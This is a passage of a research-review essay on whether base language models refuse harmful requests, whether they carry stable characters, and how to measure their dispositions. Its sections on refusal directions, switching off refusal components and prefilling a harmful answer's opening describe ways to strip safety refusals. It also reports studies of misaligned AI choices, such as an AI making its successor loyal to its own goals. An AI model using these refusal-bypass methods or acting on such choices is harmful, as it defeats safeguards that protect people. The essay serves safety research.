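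The objection is right about that way of using the formula. The idea says something definite only if there are fairly few characters, if each has stable traits, and if the same ones turn up after many different prompts. In that case, behaviours should come in bundles. Suppose a transcript contains two unrelated harmful requests, one about poison and one about burglary, and the refusal rate for each is 50%. If the two replies were independent, both would be refusals 25% of the time. If the same speaker gives both replies, and is equally likely to be the careful assistant or the reckless poster, the figure is:

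0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.45

Knowing how likely the model is to refuse each request isn't enough to determine which of these figures to expect. The full set of the model's probabilities would be enough, since it includes the probability of every pair of replies. A character is a guess about the pattern in those probabilities, which is useful because nobody can measure them all.

Paired refusals could have a simpler cause, since text that contains one refusal may tend to contain another. Clues that don't resemble the behaviour they change are better evidence. In TruthfulQA, the conspiracy theorist's sample answers made GPT-3 less truthful, although none of them concerned the test questions. Andreas puts more weight on the Professor Smith prompt, which had a larger effect, but some of that improvement may have come from the instruction about when to decline rather than from the character.

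Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This wider hostility didn't appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. The idea that the model takes on a character predicts both results, because someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes a flawed program on request is only being helpful. Neither result follows from the model simply being more likely to write insecure code. This evidence is indirect for base models, since the change came from further training and not from a prompt.

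Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested how stable the effects of describing a person in a prompt are. Their prompts asked a model to choose between two answers as a particular kind of person. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference moved. They tested seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version.

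Within a pair, multiplying the base model's effects by a single number predicted the post-trained model's effects on new questions with 62% to 79% less squared error than assuming no effect. However, in Olmo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

The pattern of changes that training produced in one pair of models usually predicted the changes in another pair poorly. In 40 of 42 comparisons, it gave worse predictions than a single multiplier for every attribute. Predictions also suffered when the prompt was reworded. In all six post-trained models that Zhou and colleagues checked, effects measured with one wording predicted those for a new wording less well than effects fitted to the new wording. Fitting to the new wording naturally helps, but it should have helped only a little if each description called up one fixed character.

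A tester can't assume that "a reckless poster" behaves the same way after every prompt that describes one. If two such prompts produce different behavior, someone defending the character explanation can reasonably reply that the wordings may call up slightly different characters. But a defender who gives this reply after every failed prediction is inventing a character for each output.

### Evidence from inside the models

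If characters are more than a way of describing text, something inside a base model should correspond to them, and changing it should change the text the model produces. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at 17 points during pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

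They had the model continue descriptions of a man called Alex, who intended harm in some versions and was harmless in others. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group of continuations and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for evil, which they call a persona vector. They then steered the model along this direction as it continued neutral prompts, and had another language model score how evil the results were from 0 to 100.

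Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, when the model wasn't yet fluent enough for the method to work. The direction for evil reached full strength early, which the researchers attribute to evil being simple and common online, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The early directions kept changing during pretraining, but they still steered the post-trained model, so post-training had evidently kept something learned in pretraining.

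This is good evidence for the second of Andreas's claims, at least for traits. But the average effect was modest and depended on the kind of text. Steering towards evil raised the score from 1.5 to about 13 in descriptions of what Alex would do, from 1.3 to about 23 in dialogue, and from 1.9 to about 9 in narration. The main results also held in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil directions taken before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

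*The Assistant Axis* had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The axis is a model's internal activity as the ordinary assistant minus its average activity across those roles. The researchers then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along axes from post-trained versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious calling less often.

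Gemma's base model also varied along almost the same main dimensions as its post-trained version when both processed the same role-play text. According to the team, post-training added other associations, such as being an AI, to this inherited character.

This doesn't show that a base model uses the axis when it predicts a reply to a harmful request. The axis and the role-play text both came from post-trained models, and the tests on base models involved only self-descriptions. In the post-trained models, pushing towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful persona. But the axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not harmfulness. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

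Steering can also change more than the researcher intends. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards sadness also affected its representation of anger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect a similar overlap between evil and rudeness, whose directions developed in parallel. The evidence for inherited characters may also look stronger than it is because, as Marks and colleagues warn, patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training creates.

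Both studies of directions deal with traits or broad types, and neither distinguishes a speaker from an author. Marks and colleagues also describe a "toxic persona" pattern in the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It grew stronger in versions of the model that harmful training had made misaligned, and steering with it increased or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so it would presumably respond to the villain's threat in the novel whether the author admired or despised him.

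## When a base model says it cannot help

Suppose a base model continues a chat transcript in which a user has asked how to make a poison, and it writes "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the assistant's reply. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so we can't explain this reply the way we would explain a finished assistant's. There are at least four ways to interpret it.

### Four readings of a refusal

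The refusal could be a true report of inability, meaning that the model wrote "I can't" because it doesn't know how to make the poison. A model that knows no chemistry might also write those words for some other reason, and they would then be true only by coincidence. Pretraining does little to connect such statements to the model's own knowledge, because people who write "I don't know how" on a forum are describing what they themselves know, and the model learns to predict when people like them would write it.

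"Can't" could also express the policy of the character whose words the model is predicting. A careful assistant would decline whether or not it knew the method. "Can't" would then mean "won't", as it does when a bank clerk says she can't discuss another customer's account.

A base model may also say it cannot help just because the phrase is common. Apologetic replies like this appear in customer service, on help forums and in chatbot transcripts, so the phrase could be a likely reply to almost any request, whoever is speaking.

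Finally, the model may have failed to follow the request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a base model given a question is likely to write another question. A stock apology can come from the same kind of failure. The small Qwen model that refused every harmful prompt in Hausa is a plausible example, since it also gave little help with harmless Hausa prompts.

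The four readings lead to different predictions about what happens when a tester changes the prompt:

| Reading | A harmless request that is just as difficult | The same request, put to a reckless character | The same request, after examples of harmless questions with good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report of inability | Refused about as often | No working answer | No working answer |
| Policy of a character | Answered | Answered, and correctly if the model has the knowledge | Still refused |
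| Common phrase | Refused about as often | Refused less, if such characters seldom use the phrase | Refused less |
| Failure to follow the request | Refused or ignored about as often | Little change | Refused less |

These are tendencies, and more than one reading can be right. A model may predict a careful assistant and also not know the chemistry. The phrase may also be common mainly after harmful requests, in which case the second and third readings lead to much the same predictions. Only the speaker's other behaviour could then show whether the phrase came from a stable character.

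### Refusals in three base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to refuse only after pretraining, as many researchers then assumed. They used three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench collection and used greedy decoding. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

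On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions of the same models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

The gap between 48% and 3% is hard to explain by the models repeating a common phrase or losing track of the request, since either would have affected harmless requests too. The gap is weaker evidence against the possibility that the models couldn't do the harmful tasks, because the harmless requests were ordinary instructions from a different collection and nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. Malware, for example, might be harder for a model to write than a packing list.

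All three prompts labelled the reply as an assistant's, which suggested a particular kind of speaker. One commenter on the post said a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" is far less scrupulous than an "assistant". The Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own chat format, so the researchers changed the labels. For LLaMA 1, they removed an introductory passage describing a helpful assistant because they didn't want the model to pick up too much from the prompt. They warned against relying on the exact refusal rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

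Because the decoding was greedy, the 48% also isn't the models' probability of refusing, which could have been higher or lower.

Phrase matching also makes errors in both directions. The phrase list in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a similar method, includes "I don't" and "I am not". A reply that begins "I don't know" therefore counts as a refusal, just like a moral objection, although the four readings are about the difference between the two. Matching can also miss refusals in unusual words. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and that the undercount varies with each model's style. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals, especially from base models, so part of the gap between 48% and 90% may be a difference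 in wording.

### Refusals that plead ignorance

Many refusals from Qwen and Gemma read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the speaker declines by claiming not to understand the request or to be unable to fulfill it.

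An experiment on the models' internal activity suggests that incompetent refusals often aren't true reports of inability, though they look like them. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in the activity of post-trained models largely controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues looked for such a direction in the base models using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracting the average activity on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. When they added LLaMA 1's direction to its activity, the model refused harmless requests too, often claiming that it didn't understand or wasn't capable. Adding a direction could in principle disrupt the model enough to make such claims true. The simpler explanation is that the model became more likely to write a refusal, and that refusals in its training text often take this form.

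LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction. Some of its outputs claiming ignorance may therefore have been accurate, even if a lack of knowledge didn't cause them.

The researchers also asked whether base models and their chat versions refuse through the same internal mechanism. Adding a refusal direction from either version made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals, which suggested that post-training had strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. In LLaMA 1, removing it made little difference. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own direction was removed, but not when LLaMA 1's was. The researchers concluded that post-training may have changed LLaMA 1 more deeply, but couldn't tell whether this was due to its older training text or its weaker abilities.

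Later studies found less in common between base models and their chat versions. Du and colleagues took directions from base models and removed them from the post-trained versions. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's reduced it only to 95%. Gemma 2 gave a similar result, still refusing 87% after the base model's direction was removed. Qwen 1.5 is a partial exception. Removing the base model's direction reduced its refusals from 85% to 13%, but adding that direction on harmless requests had much less effect than adding the chat model's own.

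*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the two directions in Olmo 3 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance, and it didn't grow over the last stage of pretraining.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because a base model may respond to the chat model's refusal direction when a researcher adds it, while having a different or weaker mechanism of its own. In either case, a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and leads to refusals doesn't depend on whether the model could have answered. This fits better with the refusal being a character's policy, or a phrase that is common after harmful requests, than with it being a report of inability.

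### Whether the models were true base models

Commenters on the post objected that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 might not be pure predictors of web text. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining text for safety, and Qwen 1.5's developers had probably mixed instruction data into its pretraining text. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, so their training text could have included ChatGPT's refusals.

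Of the original three models, LLaMA 1 provides the best evidence against this objection. Its developers collected all its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and its other sources were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. A follow-up in the comments tested another such model, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile. When the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. The follow-up then added Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. With this introduction, Pythia refused 100% of the requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

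The introduction doesn't mention safety or refusing, and if anything it encourages the assistant to answer. It also can't have removed any of Pythia's knowledge, so inability alone doesn't explain the jump from 13% to 100%. The introduction made it clearer who was speaking, and as the mixture formula shows, a few words about the speaker can change a refusal rate sharply. But the comment doesn't give a refusal rate for harmless requests. If Pythia refused those too, the introduction may have made an apology the standard reply to everything, which would fit the common-phrase reading better.

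One sceptic found the Pythia result surprising because they couldn't find refusals like these in the Pile. Another participant suggested that the refusals came from ordinary text, since people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. This would explain why older models' refusals so often include some form of "I don't know", but nobody in the discussion counted how often such phrases appear online.

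The objection holds for Qwen and Gemma. Their polished refusals aren't evidence of what a model would learn from human writing alone, because we don't know how much other text they were trained on. But the objection doesn't explain the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia. A commenter who had attributed the results to filtering and synthetic text later withdrew that comment because of LLaMA 1, but still thought synthetic text could explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

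The problem has since grown. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, then pretraining a model on them. That model would refuse because its developers had taught it to, even if they called it a base model.

### Later measurements

Other groups have since found refusals in many base models, at very different rates. Du and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to three base models. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. As an explanation, the paper suggests that developers may now build safety into pretraining, by filtering the text or adding examples written for that purpose.

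In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the refusals that Kissane and colleagues reported. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama 3 8B base model refused 48% and the Qwen 2.5 7B base model refused 35%. On another set, Llama refused 55% and Qwen refused 61%. Because the ranking reversed, a tester who used only one set would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model refuses more in general.

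Not every base model refuses. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes Falcon3-7B-Base, which has had no instruction or safety tuning, as not refusing.

The claim that base models can refuse harmful requests without assistant training has held up well. There is no typical refusal rate, because the models differ in size and training text, and the studies differ in their requests, prompts and ways of counting refusals.

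### Supplying the first words of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) changed the start of the reply instead of the request. They gave base models 330 harmful instructions, supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 then scored each output from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

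| Opening words supplied | Harmful outputs, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models looked almost as safe as their post-trained versions. The researchers explain this as an ordinary pattern in language, since text that starts by declining a request doesn't usually go on to fulfil it. A harmful answer is more likely to follow the shorter apology, perhaps because "I apologize" can also begin text that isn't a refusal, such as an apology for a late reply.

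These figures are strong evidence against taking "I cannot" literally. Llama 2 wrote harmful text for most of the instructions when its response had no preset opening, but for almost none when the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the opening caused the difference.

The experiment doesn't show how often a base model would begin a refusal by itself, because the researchers wrote the beginning. The missing 31.4% in the first row isn't a refusal rate either, because an output that repeated the question, gave vague advice or scored 4 out of 5 would also have counted as not harmful. Kissane and colleagues learned from correspondence about the study that some of the 31.4% were refusals, so Llama 2 is another model that refused although its pretraining text ended before ChatGPT's release.

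A supplied opening can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that starting each reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" made a Llama 3.1 8B model look safe on 99% of the harmful requests in one collection. The same opening raised refusals of harmless requests in another collection from 10% to 29%. A refusal was often the natural way to finish the sentence, even when the request was harmless.

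Qi and colleagues argue that post-training relies on the same shortcut. Post-training changes a model's token probabilities most in the first few tokens of its reply to a harmful request. If someone supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the post-trained models' rate of harmful output rises from near zero to over 50%. Even in a post-trained model, a refusal can therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do if its reply began differently.

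### Mistaking a refusal for inability

Someone who tests a base model for dangerous knowledge might count every refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses 48 of 100 questions about poisons, answers 39 correctly and gets 13 wrong. It would then score 39%, but if it could have answered all the refused questions correctly, it would have scored 87%. The tester knows only that the share of questions the model can answer is somewhere in this range. Leaving out the refusals gives 75%, but this could also be misleading, since the model may have refused the hardest questions or the easiest.

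Yu and colleagues provide direct evidence that refusals can hide a tendency to answer. They searched each model for a small part, less than 1% of its parameters, that could produce refusals on its own. When they switched that part off in the Llama 3 base model, refusals of harmful requests fell from 55% to zero, and the share of outputs that an automated judge called unsafe rose from 48% to 91%. In Qwen 2.5, refusals fell from 61% to below 1%, and unsafe outputs rose from 33% to 89%.

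The researchers chose which part to switch off so that the rest of the model would comply, which made this result more likely. Switching off a random part of the same size had much less effect in Llama, but in Qwen it reduced refusals from 61% to 23%, so refusals in Qwen seem to have been easy to disrupt whichever part was switched off. Still, the change didn't teach the models any new answers, so they already had the ability to write whatever they wrote afterwards.

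A multiple-choice test can reveal knowledge that a refusal hides. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), models refused open questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity more often than multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse the open questions but left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, so it changed the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

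Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee the best answer a model can give. One commenter on the Kissane post, who runs tests for dangerous capabilities, reported that rewording a prompt usually produced weaker answers than training the model further, especially for extreme harms. This is personal experience without published data, but a plausible explanation for base models is that the new wording may lead the model to imitate a speaker who is willing to answer but knows less chemistry.

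### Mistaking compliance for ability

The opposite error is to treat any reply that isn't a refusal as evidence of ability. Falcon3-7B-Base had an unsafe rate of 73% in the steering study mentioned above, but according to the study's appendix, much of this output was degenerate continuation rather than an answer to the request. The 91% that Yu and colleagues measured is also limited as evidence of ability. Their judge assessed whether the text was unsafe, not whether the instructions would work, so a recipe with the wrong ingredients could count as unsafe.

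The same output can be labeled both a refusal and unsafe. On the second set of requests, 55% of the Llama 3 base model's outputs counted as refusals and 48% as unsafe. The total exceeds 100%, so at least six of the 159 outputs were counted as both. The model may have begun by declining and then supplied something harmful, or a judge may have made a mistake, but the totals don't show which happened.

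A model can attempt an answer without the knowledge to get it right, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Kissane and colleagues read their models' outputs as well as counting refusal phrases, partly because a reply that appears to comply can contain nothing useful.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, 2026) recommends that evaluations of AI security assistants measure three things together: whether the model responds, whether its usable responses are correct, and whether someone could act on them. The same approach would suit the poison request. Suppose a base model refuses 60 times in 100 and writes 40 recipes that don't work, while another model refuses 99 times and writes one recipe that does. The second model looks much safer by its refusal rate, but only the second has shown dangerous knowledge.

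## Whether a base model has a single disposition

Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with one prompt and 100% with the same prompt plus a short description of the conversation and the assistant. A short argument suggests that there is no answer to how strongly Pythia tends to refuse in general, or how strongly another base model tends to write threats or abuse.

### The argument

A disposition is what a model would tend to do under stated conditions, so every base model has plenty of them, at least one for each frame. The argument concerns the broader tendency that people have in mind when they call a model toxic or harmless without stating any conditions:

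1. A base model has a single disposition to produce harmful text only if its rate of harmful text is fairly stable across frames, or if there is a privileged frame in which to measure it.
2. The rate varies widely with the frame.
3. No frame is privileged for a base model.
4. A base model therefore has no single disposition to produce harmful text.

Either stability or a privileged condition would be enough to speak of a single disposition. If someone is rude to friends, strangers and officials, for example, we can call that person rude without saying to whom. Water boils at about 100°C at sea level and about 70°C at the top of Mount Everest, but we can still talk about "the" boiling point because scientists have agreed on a standard pressure.

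How stable a model's rate has to be depends on what we want to use it for. If changing the frame moves the rate by 3 points, and another model's rate is 40 points higher, we can compare the two models without worrying much about frames. If changing the frame moves the rate by 80 points instead, the frame matters more than the choice of model.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who believes a base model has a single disposition has to reject at least one of them. People have reasons to doubt each one.

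### The whole pattern as the disposition

A glass is fragile even though its chance of breaking depends on how hard it is hit, so Voudouris and colleagues treat a disposition as a curve. On their view, the argument against a single disposition rests on the mistaken assumption that a disposition must be one rate. The disposition is the whole map from prompt frames to behaviour, and a base model has exactly one such map, fixed by its weights and decoding settings.

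Suppose testers measure how often two base models write a threat in three frames:

| Frame | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | 2% | 10% |
| Forum thread | 40% | 20% |
| Villain's speech in a novel | 95% | 60% |

Treating the map as the disposition preserves much that is useful. The figures are facts about the models, and they support predictions about new chat transcripts, threads and speeches of the same kind. We can also compare models within a frame and say, for example, that model A writes fewer threats than model B in chat transcripts and more in villains' speeches. If a developer trains model A further, a tester can report which parts of the map changed.

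But we can't use the map to determine which model is more threatening overall, and knowing one entry helps little in predicting the next. Someone who has seen only model A's chat transcripts would badly underestimate how threatening its villains are. A harder blow is more likely to break a glass, so we can estimate its chance of breaking at other forces from a few measurements, but nobody knows a comparable rule for frames.

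Without such a rule, the map is also too large to measure. A frame with only 20 features, each with two settings, would have 1,048,576 combinations, and sampling each one 100 times would take over 100 million continuations. Characters might provide a shortcut. A tester who knew how a few characters behave, and how likely each one is after a given prompt, could work out the rest. However, the persona effects that Zhou and colleagues measured often changed when they reworded the prompt, so the shortcut isn't reliable yet.

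Another problem is that every system has a map, so we learn nothing about a model by saying that it has a disposition in this sense. Even UNIFORM, the generator that ignores its prompt and picks tokens at random, has a map. Because that map is perfectly flat, UNIFORM has a single, though trivial, disposition by the argument's standard.

The objection is right that a base model has something lasting and measurable, but this doesn't show that the model has a single rate. Someone can accept the map and still conclude that a base model has no single disposition, as long as "single disposition" means a tendency that we can state without naming a frame.

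### A ranking that survives changes of frame

A base model's rate of abusive text could vary widely between frames and still be higher than another model's in every frame, just as a person who swears more in the pub than in church may still swear more than their friends in both places. Wide variation therefore doesn't rule out a real tendency that persists across frames.

The best evidence for it comes from an old experiment. The team behind *RealToxicityPrompts* took GPT-2, a small base model from OpenAI, and trained one copy further on non-toxic web text and another on toxic web text. Neither copy received any training as an assistant. The researchers then drew 25 continuations at a time and recorded how often at least one was toxic according to an automated scorer:

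| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, so it seems fair to say that the copy trained on toxic text was more abusive than the others without specifying the prompt condition. The size of the difference does depend on the condition. The gap between the two copies is 84 points with no prompt and 37 after toxic prompts.

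The researchers trained these copies on text chosen to make them differ. When models differ less, their ranking by toxicity may change with the type of prompt. GPT-3 was slightly more likely than GPT-2 to produce toxic text after non-toxic prompts (50% against 48%) and slightly less likely after toxic ones (87% against 88%). All the prompts were also halves of sentences from web pages, which is a narrow range of contexts compared with novels, chat transcripts and forum threads.

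### A tendency that belongs to the AI character

Tice and colleagues looked for another kind of lasting tendency, in how base models predict an AI will behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. One model received ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the main training text. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations misbehaved (for one model) or behaved well (for the other).

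They call what they measured an "alignment prior", meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt has it act as a particular persona. Because the prior depends on the persona, the term doesn't assume that a model has a single disposition. A model can have one alignment prior for an AI assistant and quite a different one for a pirate.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents covered them.

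| Text about AI in training | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The figures are the percentages of choices that were misaligned. Each base-model figure is an average over eight prompts, which combine four layouts of the question with both orders of the two options. The standard errors across the eight prompts were about two points or less, so the rates for individual prompts typically lay within about six points of their average. This variation is small enough to support the difference between 45% and 9%.

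However, all eight prompts began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, so the test shows only that the tendency is stable across rewordings of that one frame. We don't know what these base models would have chosen in the same dilemmas with a human manager or a ship's captain as the speaker, and that comparison would be needed before calling the tendency general.

Several other results from the project suggest that the tendency belongs mainly to the AI character. The base models differed minimally on a personality test of five broad traits, such as agreeableness, so the documents about well-behaved AI seem not to have made the character nicer in general. A small amount of text also changed the choices a lot. The researchers trained the ordinary model on a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Its misaligned choices on the article questions fell from 45% to about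 1% when the synthetic documents were about well-behaved AI, and rose to 74% when they were about misbehaving AI.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about a virtuous entity known only by an invented token, then told the model that it was that entity. It made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This is some evidence that training can build an alignment prior for a character other than an AI assistant. But they had also removed most text about AI from this model's training data, which reduced misaligned choices even without the stories, so it is unclear how much the stories contributed.

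OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested how far the effect of such documents extends. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on a similar amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the first two copies usually scored about the same, and on tasks that required a series of actions, the average scores of all three didn't differ significantly.

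The models had been through a lot of reinforcement learning by then, which may have removed differences that the base models had. Still, a tendency that appears in multiple-choice questions about AI but weakens in conversation is unlikely to be a single disposition.

### When the stable tendency is towards the letter A

A model can also behave very consistently across prompts for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 language models, many of them base models, 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter.

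The answers depended heavily on the options' letter labels and order. Every model leaned towards the option labelled "A", and many of the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of the question. Reversing the options for sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the base models' answers were close to evenly split among the options.

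An even split is also the wrong prediction for many of the questions. Most people in the survey answered "no" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, so a model predicting a typical respondent should have favoured "no". The even split therefore doesn't show that the models were predicting a balanced mixture of characters. More likely, many of them weren't treating the text as a survey somebody was filling in.

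Newer base models can have the same problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on opinion questions before giving them any further training. The models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers couldn't count as value preferences and left them out of their analysis.

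Suppose a model picks the first of two options 95% of the time, regardless of their content. A tester who always lists the harmful option second will measure a harmful rate of 5%, and one who always lists it first will measure 95%. Both rates could be very stable across hundreds of questions, even though they result from the order of the options and not from whether they are harmful.

Tice and colleagues guarded against this by presenting the options in both orders and by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in training. For most of their prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. But a model that ignores the options would score 50% when averaged over both orders, so the ordinary model's 45% could mean either that it predicts an AI will misbehave in nearly half of the dilemmas or that it was close to guessing in many of them. The 9%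 is much better evidence of a tendency, because guessing can't explain it.

Choosing a lettered answer also differs from writing harmful text. A base model that picks the answer in which an AI accepts being shut down might still write a villain's threat or instructions for making a poison.

### A preference that doesn't depend on the speaker

If a base model had a general preference for or against harm, we might expect it to affect the model's predictions no matter who was speaking. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test is one way to look for this, because the model has to predict how a user will report the result of a fair coin flip that decides which task the assistant must do.

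In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on 13 pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each a base model and its post-trained version. The prompts paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones. Each pair of tasks appeared in four versions to cancel out any bias toward the word "heads" or the task described first. The score was the probability of the result that led to the harmless task minus the probability of the result that led to the harmful one.

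The base models scored close to zero at every size, except the largest Qwen model, which showed a mild preference. The post-trained versions usually favoured the harmless task, some of them strongly. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, meaning it gave about 83% probability to the result that meant avoiding the harmful task.

The coin test can rule out a preference strong enough to distort even a prediction about a coin, but not tendencies that appear only when the text gives a character a choice. A good predictor of text should give heads and tails about the same probability, however it continues a villain's speech. Model A from the earlier example could write threats in 95% of villains' speeches and still score zero on the coin test.

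This also explains why the result doesn't conflict with Tice and colleagues' figures. Their base models made strong predictions about what an AI would do, and these affected their answers when the prompt said that an AI was choosing. Nguyen asked what a user would type after flipping a coin, and a character's values don't affect how a coin lands. Together, the two studies fit better with the view that a base model's tendencies belong to the characters it writes than with the view that a single preference underlies them all.

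A model's personas may still share some internal structure. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, that tracked which of two tasks the model would choose. They found it while the model acted as a helpful assistant, but it also helped predict the choices of other personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In Gemma, steering along the direction changed the model's choices.

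In the study by Gilg and colleagues, models used some of the same machinery for different characters' preferences, but the preferences themselves differed, so the shared machinery doesn't determine what a character prefers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil early in pretraining, but a model needs some representation of evil to write evil characters in any kind of story. A lasting internal feature is therefore not enough to show a lasting tendency to do harm. The models Gilg and colleagues studied also already had an assistant persona, so base models might share more or less of this machinery across characters.

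### The empty prompt

If rates vary between frames, we could still look for a privileged frame, as scientists did with pressure. The obvious candidate is no frame, which means giving the model an empty prompt and measuring how much of its output is harmful.

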